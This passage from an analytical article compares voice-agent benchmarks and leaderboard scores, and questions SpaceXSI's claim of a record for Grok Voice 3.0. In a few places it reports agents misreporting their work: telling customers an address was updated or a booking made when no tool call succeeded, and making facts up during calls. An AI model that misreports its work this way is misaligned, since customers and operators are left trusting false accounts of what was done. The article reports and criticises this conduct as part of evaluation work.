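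The two GPT-Live-1 scores are 2.4 points apart, even though the voice model handles the conversation in OpenAI's design. The backend might account for some of the difference, since a model has to answer an interruption sensibly to pass. Ordinary variation between runs might account for the rest. Grok's lead over the Astra version is 2.1 points, so it is also weak evidence of a real difference. High scores are becoming common on this test as well, with 14 of 37 models above 95% in November. Artificial Analysis dropped the test from the index in August, so Grok's 97.0% does not count toward its index score of 86.9.

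A caption in Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, the Chinese edition of the leaderboard, describes the result as a weighted average of the four measures, but the methodology page doesn't give the weights. With equal weights, a model could score 97% by getting three perfect results and 88% on interruptions. A buyer would therefore benefit from looking at the separate results for each measure, which the leaderboard also shows.

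### What the turn-taking test leaves out

Version 1.5 has two more scenarios that Artificial Analysis doesn't use, both common on support calls. In one, the user speaks to someone else, such as a customer asking a person across the room whether the light has turned green. In the other, there is unrelated speech in the background, perhaps from a television. GPT-4o Realtime responded to 91% of the remarks meant for other people and 93% of the background speech. Grok Voice 3.0's 97.0% doesn't measure how well it handles either situation.

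The percentages also leave out some of the timing, so an agent that talks over a customer for two seconds and then gives a good answer can still count as having responded. In version 1.5, Lin and colleagues separately recorded how long each model took to stop talking. Nova Sonic took more than two seconds on average to stop after an interruption began.

Some of the definitions are open to dispute. In the original benchmark, a listening sound must last less than a second and contain only one word, so an agent that murmurs "got it" while a customer pauses is counted as taking over, though few customers would object. *TurnBench* (2026), a newer turn-taking benchmark, criticizes full-duplex tests for each defining interruptions and listening sounds in its own way, without drawing on the linguistic study of conversation. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) adds that this kind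 of four-part benchmark is mostly in English, covers single turns and never changes. The recordings and the Big Bench Audio questions are also public, so developers can practice on them. There is no sign that SpaceXSI did so, but a high score on private recordings would be more convincing.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't linked the behaviors they measure to what people prefer. The leaderboard suggests that the link may be weak. In mid-November, people in Artificial Analysis's blind comparison calls liked a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live best, though it scored only 72.3% on Full Duplex Bench, and liked Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus least, though it scored 98.4%. Those callers were judging more than timing and may have cared about the voice or the answers.

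A later version of the benchmark, *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is closer to the router call. It tests agents on speech with natural hesitations and self-corrections, and checks whether they choose and carry out the right tool calls as well as when they speak. That would cover a customer who gives an account number, says "no, nine" and expects the agent to look up the corrected one. In the older test, an agent can acknowledge the correction politely and pass without having to look up an account.

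## Simulated support calls in the τ-Voice test

τ-Voice (pronounced "tau voice") tests whether a voice agent can solve a customer's problem over the phone. An AI program plays the customer, the agent handles the call, and a grading program then looks at the business's records to see whether the agent made the right changes. Grok Voice 3.0 resolved 71.6% of these calls in tests by Artificial Analysis. That was far better than the 56.5% for Grok Voice 2.0 but slightly below the 74.5% for OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra.

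Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, built the test with a researcher at Princeton University. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) describe it in *τ-Voice*. Its 278 scenarios (50 for an airline, 114 for a retailer and 114 for a telecom company) come from an older test for text agents. Sierra kept the tasks, tools and policy documents identical so that anyone can compare typed and spoken performance. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, and the result makes up a quarter of a model's index score.

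### The simulated call

Before the call, the agent receives tools for looking up and changing records, along with a policy document on what it may do for customers. In the paper, it also receives instructions to have callers spell names, email addresses and ID numbers letter by letter.

GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI text model, writes the customer's lines, including "um" and "uh". A speech generator from ElevenLabs then reads them aloud in one of seven voices. Artificial Analysis uses two control voices with standard English accents, one calm and one impatient. The other five include a woman in her early eighties who needs help with technology, a man from Dhaka who sounds far from the phone, and a hurried Senegalese man with a strong French accent.

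The simulator then makes the call harder to hear. It adds chatter or traffic noise, plus a sudden sound such as a barking dog about once a minute. It reduces the audio to telephone quality and drops about 2% of it, as a poor connection might. The caller also coughs and sometimes says "hold on" to someone else in the room, a situation that the leaderboard's turn-taking score leaves out.

The simulated caller and the agent exchange audio in 200-millisecond slices, so both can talk at once. Every two seconds, one language model decides whether the caller should interrupt, and another decides whether the caller should murmur "mm-hmm". The simulation doesn't have to run in real time, because the voice services measure time by the audio they receive. The simulator can pause between slices while GPT-4.1 generates the caller's next line, without leaving a gap in the agent's incoming audio.

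The simulated customer receives a transcript of the agent's words instead of the audio. An agent could therefore speak unclearly without lowering its score, although the researchers who reviewed 91 failed calls found the agent's speech intelligible in all of them.

When the call ends, the grading program compares the database with the one correct end state for that scenario. Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau-Voice*, a summary of the test, says the agent must also have given the customer any required information. Artificial Analysis uses GPT-4.1 to judge whether it did.

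### A jigsaw puzzle and a wrong address

Ray and colleagues describe a retail scenario in which a customer calls Google's Gemini Live to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct their address. Eight seconds in, the agent says "Hello!" over the customer, who is still explaining the first problem. A minute later the customer interrupts to say "Jigsaw first", and the agent stops talking but then stays silent for five seconds. When the customer asks someone else to wait a moment, the agent answers, "Sure, take your time."

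The researchers record these lapses separately, and none of them alone makes the agent fail. To pass, it has to verify the customer's identity, find the order, offer an exchange that the policy allows, submit the customer's choice and update the address. Here are four ways the call could end:

| What the agent does | Puzzle order | Address on file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes both requests | Correct exchange | Correct | Pass |
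| Exchanges the puzzle but only says it has changed the address | Correct exchange | Old address | Fail |
| Completes both requests but mishears the house number | Correct exchange | Wrong house | Fail |
| Can't verify the customer's identity | No exchange | Old address | Fail |

Ray and colleagues saw an outcome similar to the second in their tests, when an agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without making any tool call. A real customer would probably hang up satisfied and discover the error when the next parcel went to the old address.

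The test gives no partial credit, so an agent that exchanges the puzzle but forgets the address gets the same mark as one that does nothing. This is strict, but customers who have to call again about the address probably wouldn't consider the call resolved either. The lack of partial credit also means a buyer can't tell from a 71.6% score whether the other 28.4% of calls nearly succeeded or failed badly.

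### What models lose on the phone

Working in text, GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks on its first attempt. Ray and colleagues then gave the same tasks to three voice models released between December 2025 and February 2026. Some calls were "clean", with American accents, ordinary phone audio, and no noise or interruptions. Others were "realistic", with all the difficulties described above.

| Model | Text | Clean calls | Realistic calls |
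|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 85% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1, without reasoning | 54% | – | – |
| xAI's Grok voice agent | – | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 | – | 49% | 35% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Live | – | 31% | 26% |

Even on clean calls, the best voice model scored 34 points below GPT-5. Some of that gap has little to do with speech, because GPT-5 could reason for as long as it needed before each reply. GPT-4.1 replied without that extra reasoning, and the Grok model came within three points of it on clean calls.

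Later results also suggest that reasoning matters a great deal. Sierra's blog post about the test, *𝜏-voice*, credits explicit reasoning for a 29-point jump on the company's leaderboard when Grok Voice 1.0 arrived. On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, Google's Gemini 3.8 Live resolved 30.1% of calls, while its Extended Thinking version resolved 68.6%. GPT-Live-1 rose from 59.3% to 74.5% when its backend changed from Sol at low reasoning effort to Astra at medium. The same change added only about a point on the spoken puzzles, which involve no policies or tools.

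Speech still causes plenty of trouble. To find out which parts of a realistic call did the damage, Ray and colleagues added them one at a time to the clean retail calls:

| Added difficulty | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | −4 | −4 | −2 | −4 |
| Accents | −1 | −11 | −18 | −10 |
| Interruptions and listening sounds | −11 | −14 | +4 | −7 |
| All three | −15 | −26 | −10 | −17 |

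*Change in percentage points from the clean retail calls.*

Accents cut the Grok model's score from 48% to 30%. A loss that large would be a serious problem for a company like Starlink, whose customers speak English with many accents. It may be partly chance, though, because the same model lost only 10 points when the test combined accents, noise and interruptions. The accents also came from a speech generator, and the researchers call the results indicative. The model predates Grok Voice 1.0, so the figures show a weakness that SpaceXSI needed to fix, but not whether version 3.0 still has it.

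Two annotators also reviewed 91 failed calls to find the first serious mistake in each. Of these calls, 43 were on tasks that text models could do but most voice models couldn't, even on a clear line. The other 48 were on tasks that most voice models could do on a clear line but not in realistic calls. The agent made the first serious mistake in 77 calls. Those mistakes included 29 logic errors, 26 transcription errors and 12 cases in which the agent made something up.

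Verifying the customer's identity caused the most trouble. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out, and then couldn't open the account. If the agent in the router call never gets past the account number, the call can't test how well it diagnoses a router. QCon AI's *Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild* (2026), the abstract of a talk on the test, says that small distortions build up over several turns until the agent sends the wrong tool call, and that a single bad transcription is rarely the whole problem.

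The simulated customer made the first serious mistake in the remaining 14 calls, so some of the failures in any τ-Voice score may not be the model's fault. In other ways the test is too easy. The customer is more patient than most people and has a perfect memory. The tools also respond instantly, so Grok gains little from talking while it looks something up.

### Grok Voice 3.0 and the "new record"

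These were the leading τ-Voice scores in mid-November 2026, with some older models for comparison:

| Model | Company | Calls resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1 | Phonic | 79.9% |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra) | OpenAI | 74.5% (one trial) |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | SpaceXSI | 71.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | Google | 68.6% |
| GPT-Live-1 (Sol) | OpenAI | 59.3% (one trial) |
| Grok Voice 2.0 | SpaceXSI | 56.5% |
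| Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | Alibaba | 54.6% |
| Grok Voice 1.0 | SpaceXSI | 52.1% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 High | OpenAI | 45.7% (two trials) |

Grok Voice 3.0 did not set a record on τ-Voice, although SpaceXSI opened its announcement by saying that the model "sets a new record for resolving customer support calls". Riley reported on launch day that OpenAI's model was ahead, and each model's score was the same then as in November.

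The opening paragraph doesn't name the test behind the record. SpaceXSI may have meant the task success rate in Artificial Analysis's calls with real people, where Grok led the November leaderboard at 94.8%, or Grok's accuracy on EVA-Bench. Either record would be worth advertising, but a reader who sees "customer support calls" could easily assume the record came from the simulated support calls in the same index.

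The announcement's comparison table makes this harder to notice because it omits τ-Voice. It lists the overall index, Big Bench Audio, preference votes, task success and Full Duplex Bench. The table for version 2.0 included τ-Voice and showed Grok with the highest score. According to 杨, SpaceXSI did report the new score of 71.6%, describing it as on a par with GPT-Live-1's, with 40% less delay.

"On a par" is a fair description. Artificial Analysis averages the three newest trials of a model where it has them, but it had run GPT-Live-1 only once. If each of the 278 calls is treated as an independent draw, the standard error of that single run, which is the typical size of its random error, is

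√(0.745 × 0.255 / 278) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points.

The standard error rises to 2.8 points if the three industries count equally, because the 50 airline calls then carry as much weight as the 114 in each of the others. OpenAI's lead is 2.9 points, or about eight calls. Grok's average also has some random error, which brings the standard error of the difference to about three points. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much roughly one time in three. More runs of GPT-Live-1 could widen the lead or reverse it.

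Grok's three-point lead over Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking is also too small to be sure of. Phonic 1's lead over Grok is more solid, at 8.3 points, or about 23 more resolved calls in every 278. So by the end of October, Grok was clearly behind one competitor on this test and roughly level with two others.

The improvement since version 2.0 is much larger. Grok Voice 3.0 resolved 15.1 percentage points more of the calls, or about 42 more in every 278, whereas version 2.0 had gained only 4.4 points over version 1.0. The latest gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it is probably the most useful τ-Voice result for a company already using Grok.

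### Two scores for Grok Voice 1.0

Grok Voice 1.0 has two very different τ-Voice scores. In April, xAI announced that the model ranked first on Sierra's leaderboard, with a score of 67.3% according to Doolpa's *xAI Launches grok-voice-think-fast-1.0* (2026). Grok also ranked first in Artificial Analysis's own first results, but with only 52.1%, according to BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*.

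The news site Claw Times also listed the scores of three other models on the April leaderboard, and Artificial Analysis has tested all of them:

| Model | Sierra's leaderboard, April | Artificial Analysis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice 1.0 | 67.3% | 52.1% | −15.2 |
| Grok Voice Fast 1.0 | 38.3% | 27.4% | −10.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 43.8% | 37.7% | −6.1 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 35.3% | 38.8% | +3.5 |

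*The Artificial Analysis figure for Gemini is for its high reasoning setting. The minimal setting scored 26.2%.*

A 15-point difference is too big to be chance. Both versions use the same 278 scenarios, with GPT-4.1 as the customer and ElevenLabs for the voices, so none of these can explain it. The averaging method cannot explain it either. Counting every call equally instead of every industry equally would move a score by only about 15% of the gap between the airline result and the average of the other two industries. Grok could lose 15 points that way only if it resolved almost every call in some industries and almost none in another.

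Sierra's figures are also unlikely to have come from the easier, clean calls. The leaderboard's 35.3% for GPT-Realtime-1.5 matches the 35% that Ray and colleagues measured on realistic calls, and xAI described the leaderboard as a test under realistic conditions.

One known difference is the caller voices. Sierra keeps its official voices private but gives outsiders a script that generates similar ones. Artificial Analysis made its own by adapting Sierra's public descriptions. Two voices made from the same description of a "strong Bengali accent" could differ a good deal in how hard they are to understand. The older Grok model's score fell more with accented callers than its rivals' scores did, and the two Grok models have the largest drops in the table, so the voices are the most plausible explanation.

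The voices don't explain the whole gap. Accents cost GPT-Realtime-1.5 11 points on the retail calls in the paper, yet its score went up when Artificial Analysis tested it. Different model settings, or updates to the models between the two sets of tests, could also have contributed. Running both sets of voices on the same version of Grok would show how much of the gap comes from the voices.

xAI later adopted the lower number. The announcement of Grok Voice 2.0 gives xAI's comparison of the two versions as 56.5% against 52.1%, with Artificial Analysis as the source. Anyone who put the April figure beside the newer ones would think that Grok had become much worse in version 2.0 and then improved only slightly on version 1.0 in version 3.0. The Artificial Analysis scores give a consistent series: 52.1%, 56.5% and 71.6%.

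The choice of figure also affects how close voice agents seem to be to text agents. Sierra divided its 67% by the best text models' 85% and concluded that voice agents had kept about 79% of text agents' ability. Using the 52.1% score instead would give 61%.

### Version 2.0

Artificial Analysis has begun to use τ-Voice 2.0, Sierra's revised version of the test, which has a different simulated customer and fewer tasks. It charts the two versions separately because their scores are not comparable.

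| | τ-Voice 1.0 | τ-Voice 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 278 | 150 |
| Airline, retail, telecom | 50, 114, 114 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Simulated customer | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.5, at low reasoning effort |
| Customer voices | Seven | Two |
| Score | Average of up to three trials | Average of three trials |

*The details are for the tests as Artificial Analysis runs them.*

In the new version of the test, if the simulated customer contradicts its instructions, Artificial Analysis discards the call and runs it again, up to three times. It also reruns calls lost to technical faults. A model should therefore lose fewer points than in the old version for errors it didn't cause.

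With only 150 scenarios, though, chance has more influence. For a model that resolves 70% of calls, the standard error of a three-trial average would be about 2.2 points, compared with 1.6 for three trials of the old test, again assuming calls are independent. The smaller range of voices could also matter, because accents affected some models so much. A company with callers from many countries would learn less from two voices than from seven, unless the two were unusually hard to understand.

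GPT-Live-1 is also tested under slightly different conditions from other models. Its voice model gets extra instructions to pass reasoning and tool calls to the backend, and the simulated customer generates its speech in real time. Other models get only the shared instructions and the standard simulated customer. Both differences are Sierra's default settings for GPT-Live, and a two-part system may well need instructions for dividing the work. Still, if GPT-Live-1 leads Grok by two or three points on the new test, the extra instructions could be part of the reason.

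By 23 November, Artificial Analysis was charting results from version 2.0 of the test, but the summary table on the same page still had the version 1.0 scores. Grok Voice 3.0's 71.6% in that table is therefore a version 1.0 score and isn't comparable with another model's version 2.0 score.

### Banking questions and exact details

Artificial Analysis has also published the rules for two more specialized tests, τ-Banking and τ-Entity. Its leaderboard had no section for either test on 23 November, so it listed no Grok scores for them.

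In τ-Banking, the agent works for a fictional bank and answers questions about accounts, credit cards and payments. It has to search a collection of 698 documents during the call to find the rules it needs, whereas in τ-Voice it is given the policy document at the start. Many real businesses have far more rules than would fit in an agent's instructions, so the banking test may be more realistic for them. τ-Banking has 97 tasks, and Artificial Analysis runs each one once. For a model that resolves half of them, the standard error would be about five percentage points, so small differences between models would mean very little.

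τ-Entity isolates the problem that stopped so many of the agents in the original paper: getting one detail exactly right. The agent calls a customer of a clinic, a car repair service or a hotel to fill in a missing piece of information, such as a name, a phone number or a medication. It can ask the customer to repeat or spell the answer, and it can read the answer back, but it has only four minutes.

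The test runs each of these 200 tasks three times, once under regular conditions, once with heavy noise on the line, and once with heavy speech effects. The agent must record the exact value all three times to get credit. If it has a 90% chance of success on each call and the errors are independent, it will pass about 73% of the tasks (0.9³). A score of 73% could therefore come from an agent that gets 90% of details right, which would still send one router in ten to the wrong address if nobody caught the mistake.

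## Blind calls with real people

In the Speech Agent Arena, human callers replace the simulated customer. Artificial Analysis gives each caller a task to complete with two voice agents, hides the agents' names, and asks which call the caller preferred. The Arena supplies half of the Speech to Speech Index through two of the index's four results, which measure how much people like a model and how often it completes the task. At launch, Grok Voice 3.0 had a preference rating of 1070 and a task success rate of 94.8%.

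The Arena opened in August 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), a third party supplies and screens the callers, who are paid. All but one of the scenarios are private, which makes it harder for developers to tune their models to them.

### Booking a dentist twice

Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview* sets out the public scenario in full. The participant plays Joanne Mitchell, a new patient booking a dental check-up. She has a card with instructions to give her member number, ask for Tuesday at 9:30am, and accept the earliest free morning if that time is unavailable. She should also have the clinic read the booking back to her.

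The model plays Alex, the receptionist at Brightwater Dental. Its instructions contain the clinic's opening hours and two policies, one of which forbids double-booking. They also tell it to keep its replies short and never to guess a fact it could look up. Its six tools let it find the patient's record, check for free slots, book one, save the caller's details, refer a problem to a supervisor and end the call.

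The participant calls one model, then the other with the same request, and picks a winner. Ties aren't allowed. The participant also answers diagnostic questions and can report trouble hearing or understanding the agent, but neither affects the vote. The four demonstration calls on the overview page last between two and just over three minutes.

Of the 35 scenarios, 15 need tools. One of these is ordering two different pizzas and a side dish for less than $45 including delivery. In the other 20, the caller only wants information, such as a swimming pool's Sunday hours or the price of a beginners' yoga class, and the model already has the answers in its instructions.

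The Arena includes some cascaded systems, although the index covers only models that handle audio directly. In August, one from ElevenLabs came fifth on preference, ahead of Grok Voice 2.0, and third on task success, behind it. Two others, from Deepgram and Inworld, did much worse on both measures. Artificial Analysis tests each cascade largely as the vendor ships it, so a company that chose its own components might get different results.

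### From votes to a rating

Artificial Analysis turns the votes into Elo ratings, best known from chess. It uses the Bradley–Terry method, which looks for the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. The method can compare two models that were never paired directly by using their results against other models.

A rating means nothing on its own. The difference between two ratings gives the share of comparisons that each model should win:

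expected share for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

At launch, Grok Voice 3.0 had 1070 points and GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra had 1048. With a lead of 22 points, Grok's expected share is

1 / (1 + 10^(−22/400)) ≈ 0.532.

So if 100 people tried both, about 53 would prefer Grok and 47 would prefer GPT-Live-1. Most callers wouldn't notice a difference that small.

It may not exist. The launch table has no margins of error, but Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* gave them for older models in September. The 95% confidence intervals were about 27 to 30 points either side of the rating for models with roughly 650 to 800 calls, and about 40 points either side for two Qwen models with fewer than 200 calls. Grok Voice 2.0 ranked ninth, with a likely range of sixth to thirteenth.

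If Grok Voice 3.0 and GPT-Live-1 each have a margin of 28 points and their errors are independent, the margin on the difference is √(28² + 28²), or about 40 points. The real gap could be anything from an 18-point lead for GPT-Live-1 to a 62-point lead for Grok, giving Grok an expected share of between 47% and 59%. Using direct comparisons alone, it would take about 960 rounds between these two models to tell a 53–47 split from an even one.

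The margins may also have been wider than that at launch, because Artificial Analysis publishes a model's rating once the model has appeared in 100 calls and the rating's margin is no more than 75 points.

Grok Voice 3.0's improvement over version 2.0 is easier to believe. The new version led by 59 points in the launch table and by 68 in mid-November, so people should prefer it in 58% to 60% of comparisons between the two.

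Ratings from different months are harder to compare. Grok Voice 2.0 had 908 points in September, 1011 in SpaceXSI's October table and 991 in mid-November. Much of that change comes from the scale, because Artificial Analysis fixes GPT-Realtime-1.5 at 1000 points and rates the other models relative to it. All 16 other models that appear on both the September and November leaderboards gained points, typically a little over 40. Such a widespread gain probably means that GPT-Realtime-1.5 did worse in the later votes, which raised the other models' ratings.

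By mid-November, Grok Voice 3.0 had dropped to 1059 and GPT-Live-1 with Astra to 1027, widening Grok's lead to 32 points. According to *音声対話ベンチマークの方法論*, the Japanese edition of its methodology, Artificial Analysis then recalculated all the Arena results for December. Ratings from October or November shouldn't be compared with ratings from after that change.

### Which calls count

A vote shows which call a person preferred, but not whether the task was completed, such as booking a dentist appointment. For the 15 scenarios with tools, Artificial Analysis therefore also calculates a task success rate, using two AI judges.

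The first judge reads the transcript and decides whether the participant gave the model a fair chance. Participants can change their minds, phrase things in their own way or accept an alternative the model offers. The judge excludes the call if the participant abandons the task, refuses to give information the model needs, or asks for something that contradicts the card. It also excludes calls whose transcripts are too damaged or contradictory to assess.

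The second judge compares the remaining transcripts with the record of the model's tool calls. It looks for the final call or calls that complete the task, and checks that the details match what the participant last asked for. These are some of the verdicts the rules would give for the dental booking:

| What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Tuesday is full, and the model books the earliest free morning | Success |
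| The first booking attempt fails, and the second goes through | Success |
| The model books the right time but never reads it back | Success |
| The model says "you're all set" but books nothing | Failure |
| The model books the right time and a second appointment as well | Failure |
| The model gets one digit of the phone number wrong in the booking | Failure |
| The participant insists on an afternoon | Excluded |

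The judge is lenient about names. Recording "Joanne Mitchell" as "Joan Mitchell" would probably pass if the caller never spelled "Joanne" and the clinic could still tell who she was. The judge is stricter about messages to a supervisor, which must describe both the problem and what the customer wants done. A model fails if its message is for one refund when the customer wanted two, even if the supervisor receives it.

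The third row of the table shows a gap in the measure. The card tells participants to have the booking read back, and a caller may well be annoyed if the model doesn't, but only the final tool call counts towards task success. OpenAI's *Voice agent evaluation* recommends a stricter check for a restaurant booking in which the caller says August 7 and immediately corrects it to August 6. To pass, the agent must make exactly one reservation for the right date and confirm it only after the tool has succeeded. Under the Arena's rules, an agent that confirmed too early would still pass as long as the booking then went through.

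### How certain is 94.8%?

Artificial Analysis gives each task success rate a 95% confidence interval, using a formula called the Wilson interval. If *p* is the success rate, *n* is the number of eligible conversations and *z* is 1.96, the two ends of the interval are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

When a percentage is near 100%, the Wilson interval extends further below it than above it. This works better than adding and subtracting the same margin, which can produce an upper limit above 100%.

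The November leaderboard doesn't give the number of eligible conversations for Grok Voice 3.0. For version 2.0, the September interval of 91.5% to 96.8% implies a little under 300, which makes sense given that the model had 648 calls and fewer than half the scenarios use tools. With 300 conversations, the calculation for version 3.0 is

(0.9544 ± 0.0259) / 1.0128,

or about 91.7% to 96.8%. With only 60 conversations, the number implied by the September interval for one of the Qwen models, it would be about 86% to 98%.

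Grok's lead over GPT-Live-1 with Astra looks real if both models had around 300 eligible conversations. GPT-Live-1 succeeded in 87.4% of them, which gives an interval of about 83.2% to 90.7%, entirely below Grok's. Phonic 1, at 92.3%, and the standard version of Gemini 3.8 Live, at 93.2%, are too close to Grok to tell apart.

The scores also show no sign that Grok got better at these tasks between versions. Version 2.0 scored 94.7% in August and 94.6% in October, so version 3.0 leads it by less than one success in 300 conversations. If this is the "new record" for resolving support calls in SpaceXSI's announcement, Grok Voice 2.0 held the previous one.

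### Popular models that fail

In mid-November, the model that people liked best failed about a quarter of its tasks. These were the Arena results for the most popular models and a few others, according to Artificial Analysis:

| Model | Preference Elo | Task success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Minimal | 1089 | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 1074 | 93.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live High | 1062 | 71.8% |
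| Grok Voice 3.0 | 1059 | 94.8% |
| GPT-Live-1 (Sol) | 1037 | 90.9% |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra) | 1027 | 87.4% |
| Phonic 1 | 1012 | 92.3% |
| Grok Voice 2.0 | 991 | 94.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | 966 | 89.1% |
| Nova 2.0 Sonic | 964 | 57.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Minimal was 30 points ahead of Grok Voice 3.0, so people should prefer it in about 54% of comparisons. But it failed 25.4% of its tasks, compared with 5.2% for Grok. A dental clinic that chose its voice agent by preference alone would risk having patients arrive for appointments that didn't exist.

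One reason is that people can't hear a failed tool call. Artificial Analysis found that some agents sounded as though they had completed the caller's request when the final tool call had failed. "You're booked for Wednesday at nine" sounds the same whether or not there is a booking. A real patient would discover the missing booking on Wednesday, but the participant votes as soon as the second conversation ends.

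The vote also covers all 35 scenarios, 20 of which don't involve a tool call, so a model could fail every booking and still win votes for explaining the pool's opening hours well. Artificial Analysis calculates separate ratings for scenarios with and without tools. The rating with tools is more relevant to a business that wants an agent to take action, though it still depends on what people heard.

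When Artificial Analysis reviewed some of the calls, it found that the popular models tended to answer quickly, sound natural and make fewer odd noises. It also found that preference generally rises as the wait for an answer gets shorter, but there are large exceptions. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live High took almost three seconds to start answering in a separate speed test and was still third on preference in November. Eleven Realtime v1 Max took just over half a second and had only 990 points.

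In the Arena, better-liked models were also somewhat more successful at their tasks on average. Across the 25 models with both results in mid-November, the correlation between preference and task success was about 0.4, and Grok Voice 3.0 and the standard Gemini 3.8 Live were near the top on both. By contrast, Hugging Face's *A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)* reports a consistent trade-off in tests of 20 systems, where the more accurate agents tended to give callers a worse experience.

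### The Gemini missing from the announcement

Grok Voice 3.0 had the highest preference rating of the four models in SpaceXSI's launch table. The only Google model listed was Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, at 990 points. The table left out the standard Gemini 3.8 Live, which in mid-November had 1074 points, 15 more than Grok, and a task success rate 1.6 percentage points lower than Grok's. Neither gap is large enough to be sure which model is better, but a reader of the announcement would have thought Google was far behind on preference.

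There is a reasonable case for SpaceXSI's choice of the Extended Thinking version, since it has the higher overall score of the two, 82.6 against 74.5, and it is normal to compare a new product with a competitor's highest-ranked one. But the preference row is misleading by itself, because the table leaves out three Google models that were ahead of Grok in mid-November.

The ranking of the two versions of Gemini 3.8 Live also depends on the test. Extra thinking more than doubled Google's score on the simulated support calls of τ-Voice, but it seems to have made results worse in the Arena. There, the thinking version's task success was four points lower, and the 108-point gap in preference means that people would be expected to choose the standard version almost two times in three. OpenAI's results show a similar but less clear pattern. GPT-Live-1 did slightly better in the Arena with Sol as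 its backend than with the more powerful Astra, although Astra was 15 points ahead on τ-Voice.

Booking a dental check-up doesn't require much reasoning, so callers gain little from waiting for a model to do more.

### What short, friendly calls leave out

The standard Gemini 3.8 Live resolved fewer than a third of its τ-Voice calls but completed 93% of its Arena tasks, so the Arena's tasks must be much easier. Grok's scores also suggest this. Version 3.0 gained 15 points on τ-Voice but almost nothing on Arena task success, which was already too high to improve much.

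The dental booking has one goal, a few tools and two short policies. In the router call, the agent has many more tools and must work out why the internet is down, decide whether the customer qualifies for a replacement and calculate a credit. A mistake in one step of a call like that can ruin the next, and a two-minute booking has fewer chances for this to happen.

Some of the private scenarios are more complex than the public one. The judges' instructions refer to cases where the customer has to accept or reject a partial solution, and others where the model has to take a complaint to a supervisor. These sound more like real support work, but Artificial Analysis doesn't publish a separate success rate for them.

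Participants are also unusually well prepared. Joanne Mitchell has her member number in front of her, knows exactly what she wants, has no toothache and loses nothing if the booking fails. A Starlink customer may be calling for the third time after three days offline, unable to find the account number. Paying people to follow a card makes the comparison fair, because both models get the same request, but it excludes most of the callers who make support work difficult.

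The rules for excluding calls have a similar effect. A conversation usually isn't counted if the participant refuses to give a phone number or gives up before making the request. This makes sense for measuring the model rather than the participant, but a support line can't exclude its confused customers, so its success rate is likely to be lower than the Arena's.

Another blind test, by the data company Scale AI, instead lets people talk about whatever they like. In *Voice Showdown*, Gosai, Gu and colleagues describe how it places comparisons inside users' real conversations, in more than 60 languages and various noisy places. It ranked two of the same models in the opposite order from the Arena. VentureBeat's *Scale AI launches Voice Showdown* lists 962 points for GPT Realtime and 920 for the newer GPT Realtime 1.5, whereas the Arena had the newer model 33 points ahead in mid-November.

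The two tests use separate scales, so only the models' rankings can be compared. Gosai and colleagues found that GPT Realtime 1.5 often replied in the wrong language after misunderstanding a short, noisy request. A customer calling from a train might trigger that fault, which would seldom appear when someone reads from a card in a quiet room. Voice Showdown is also a limited guide to support calls, because its users compare spoken replies without a set task for the model to complete.

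Participants with a script also have little reason to sound unsure. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026), voice models can miss hesitation or uncertainty. Suppose the agent in the router call asks whether the customer has tried a restart, and the customer answers with a doubtful "yes". The Arena's judges work from transcripts, where that answer looks the same as a confident one. An agent that ignored the doubt and ordered a new router could get full marks for task success. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a paper on testing voice AI with real accents, emotion and noise, recommends giving each model a profile of separate abilities instead of a single score. For a support line, a model's ability to hear doubt might matter more than a 30-point lead in Elo.

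## How the index is computed and who has led it

Artificial Analysis combines four results into the Speech to Speech Index, with a weight of one quarter each:

index = (Big Bench Audio + τ-Voice + Arena Score + task success rate) / 4

Three of these are percentages that go into the formula unchanged: the share of spoken puzzles a model answers correctly, the share of simulated support calls it resolves, and the share of Arena tasks it completes. The Arena's preference votes produce an Elo rating, and it makes no sense to average 1070 Elo points with three percentages. Artificial Analysis therefore converts the rating to a figure between 0 and 100:

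Arena Score = 100 / (1 + 10^((800 − frozen Elo) / 400))

This is the formula for the expected share of wins between two models, with an imaginary opponent rated 800. A real model happened to be close to that level in mid-November, when Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus had 798 points. Grok Voice 3.0 had 1070 points at launch, which gives an Arena Score of

100 / (1 + 10^(−270/400)) ≈ 82.6.

So about 83 people in 100 should prefer Grok to a model like that one. These are the full calculations for the three leading companies in October:

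| Model | Big Bench Audio | τ-Voice | Arena Score | Task success | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 98.5 | 71.6 | 82.6 | 94.8 | 86.9 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra) | 90.1 | 74.5 | 80.7 | 87.4 | 83.2 |
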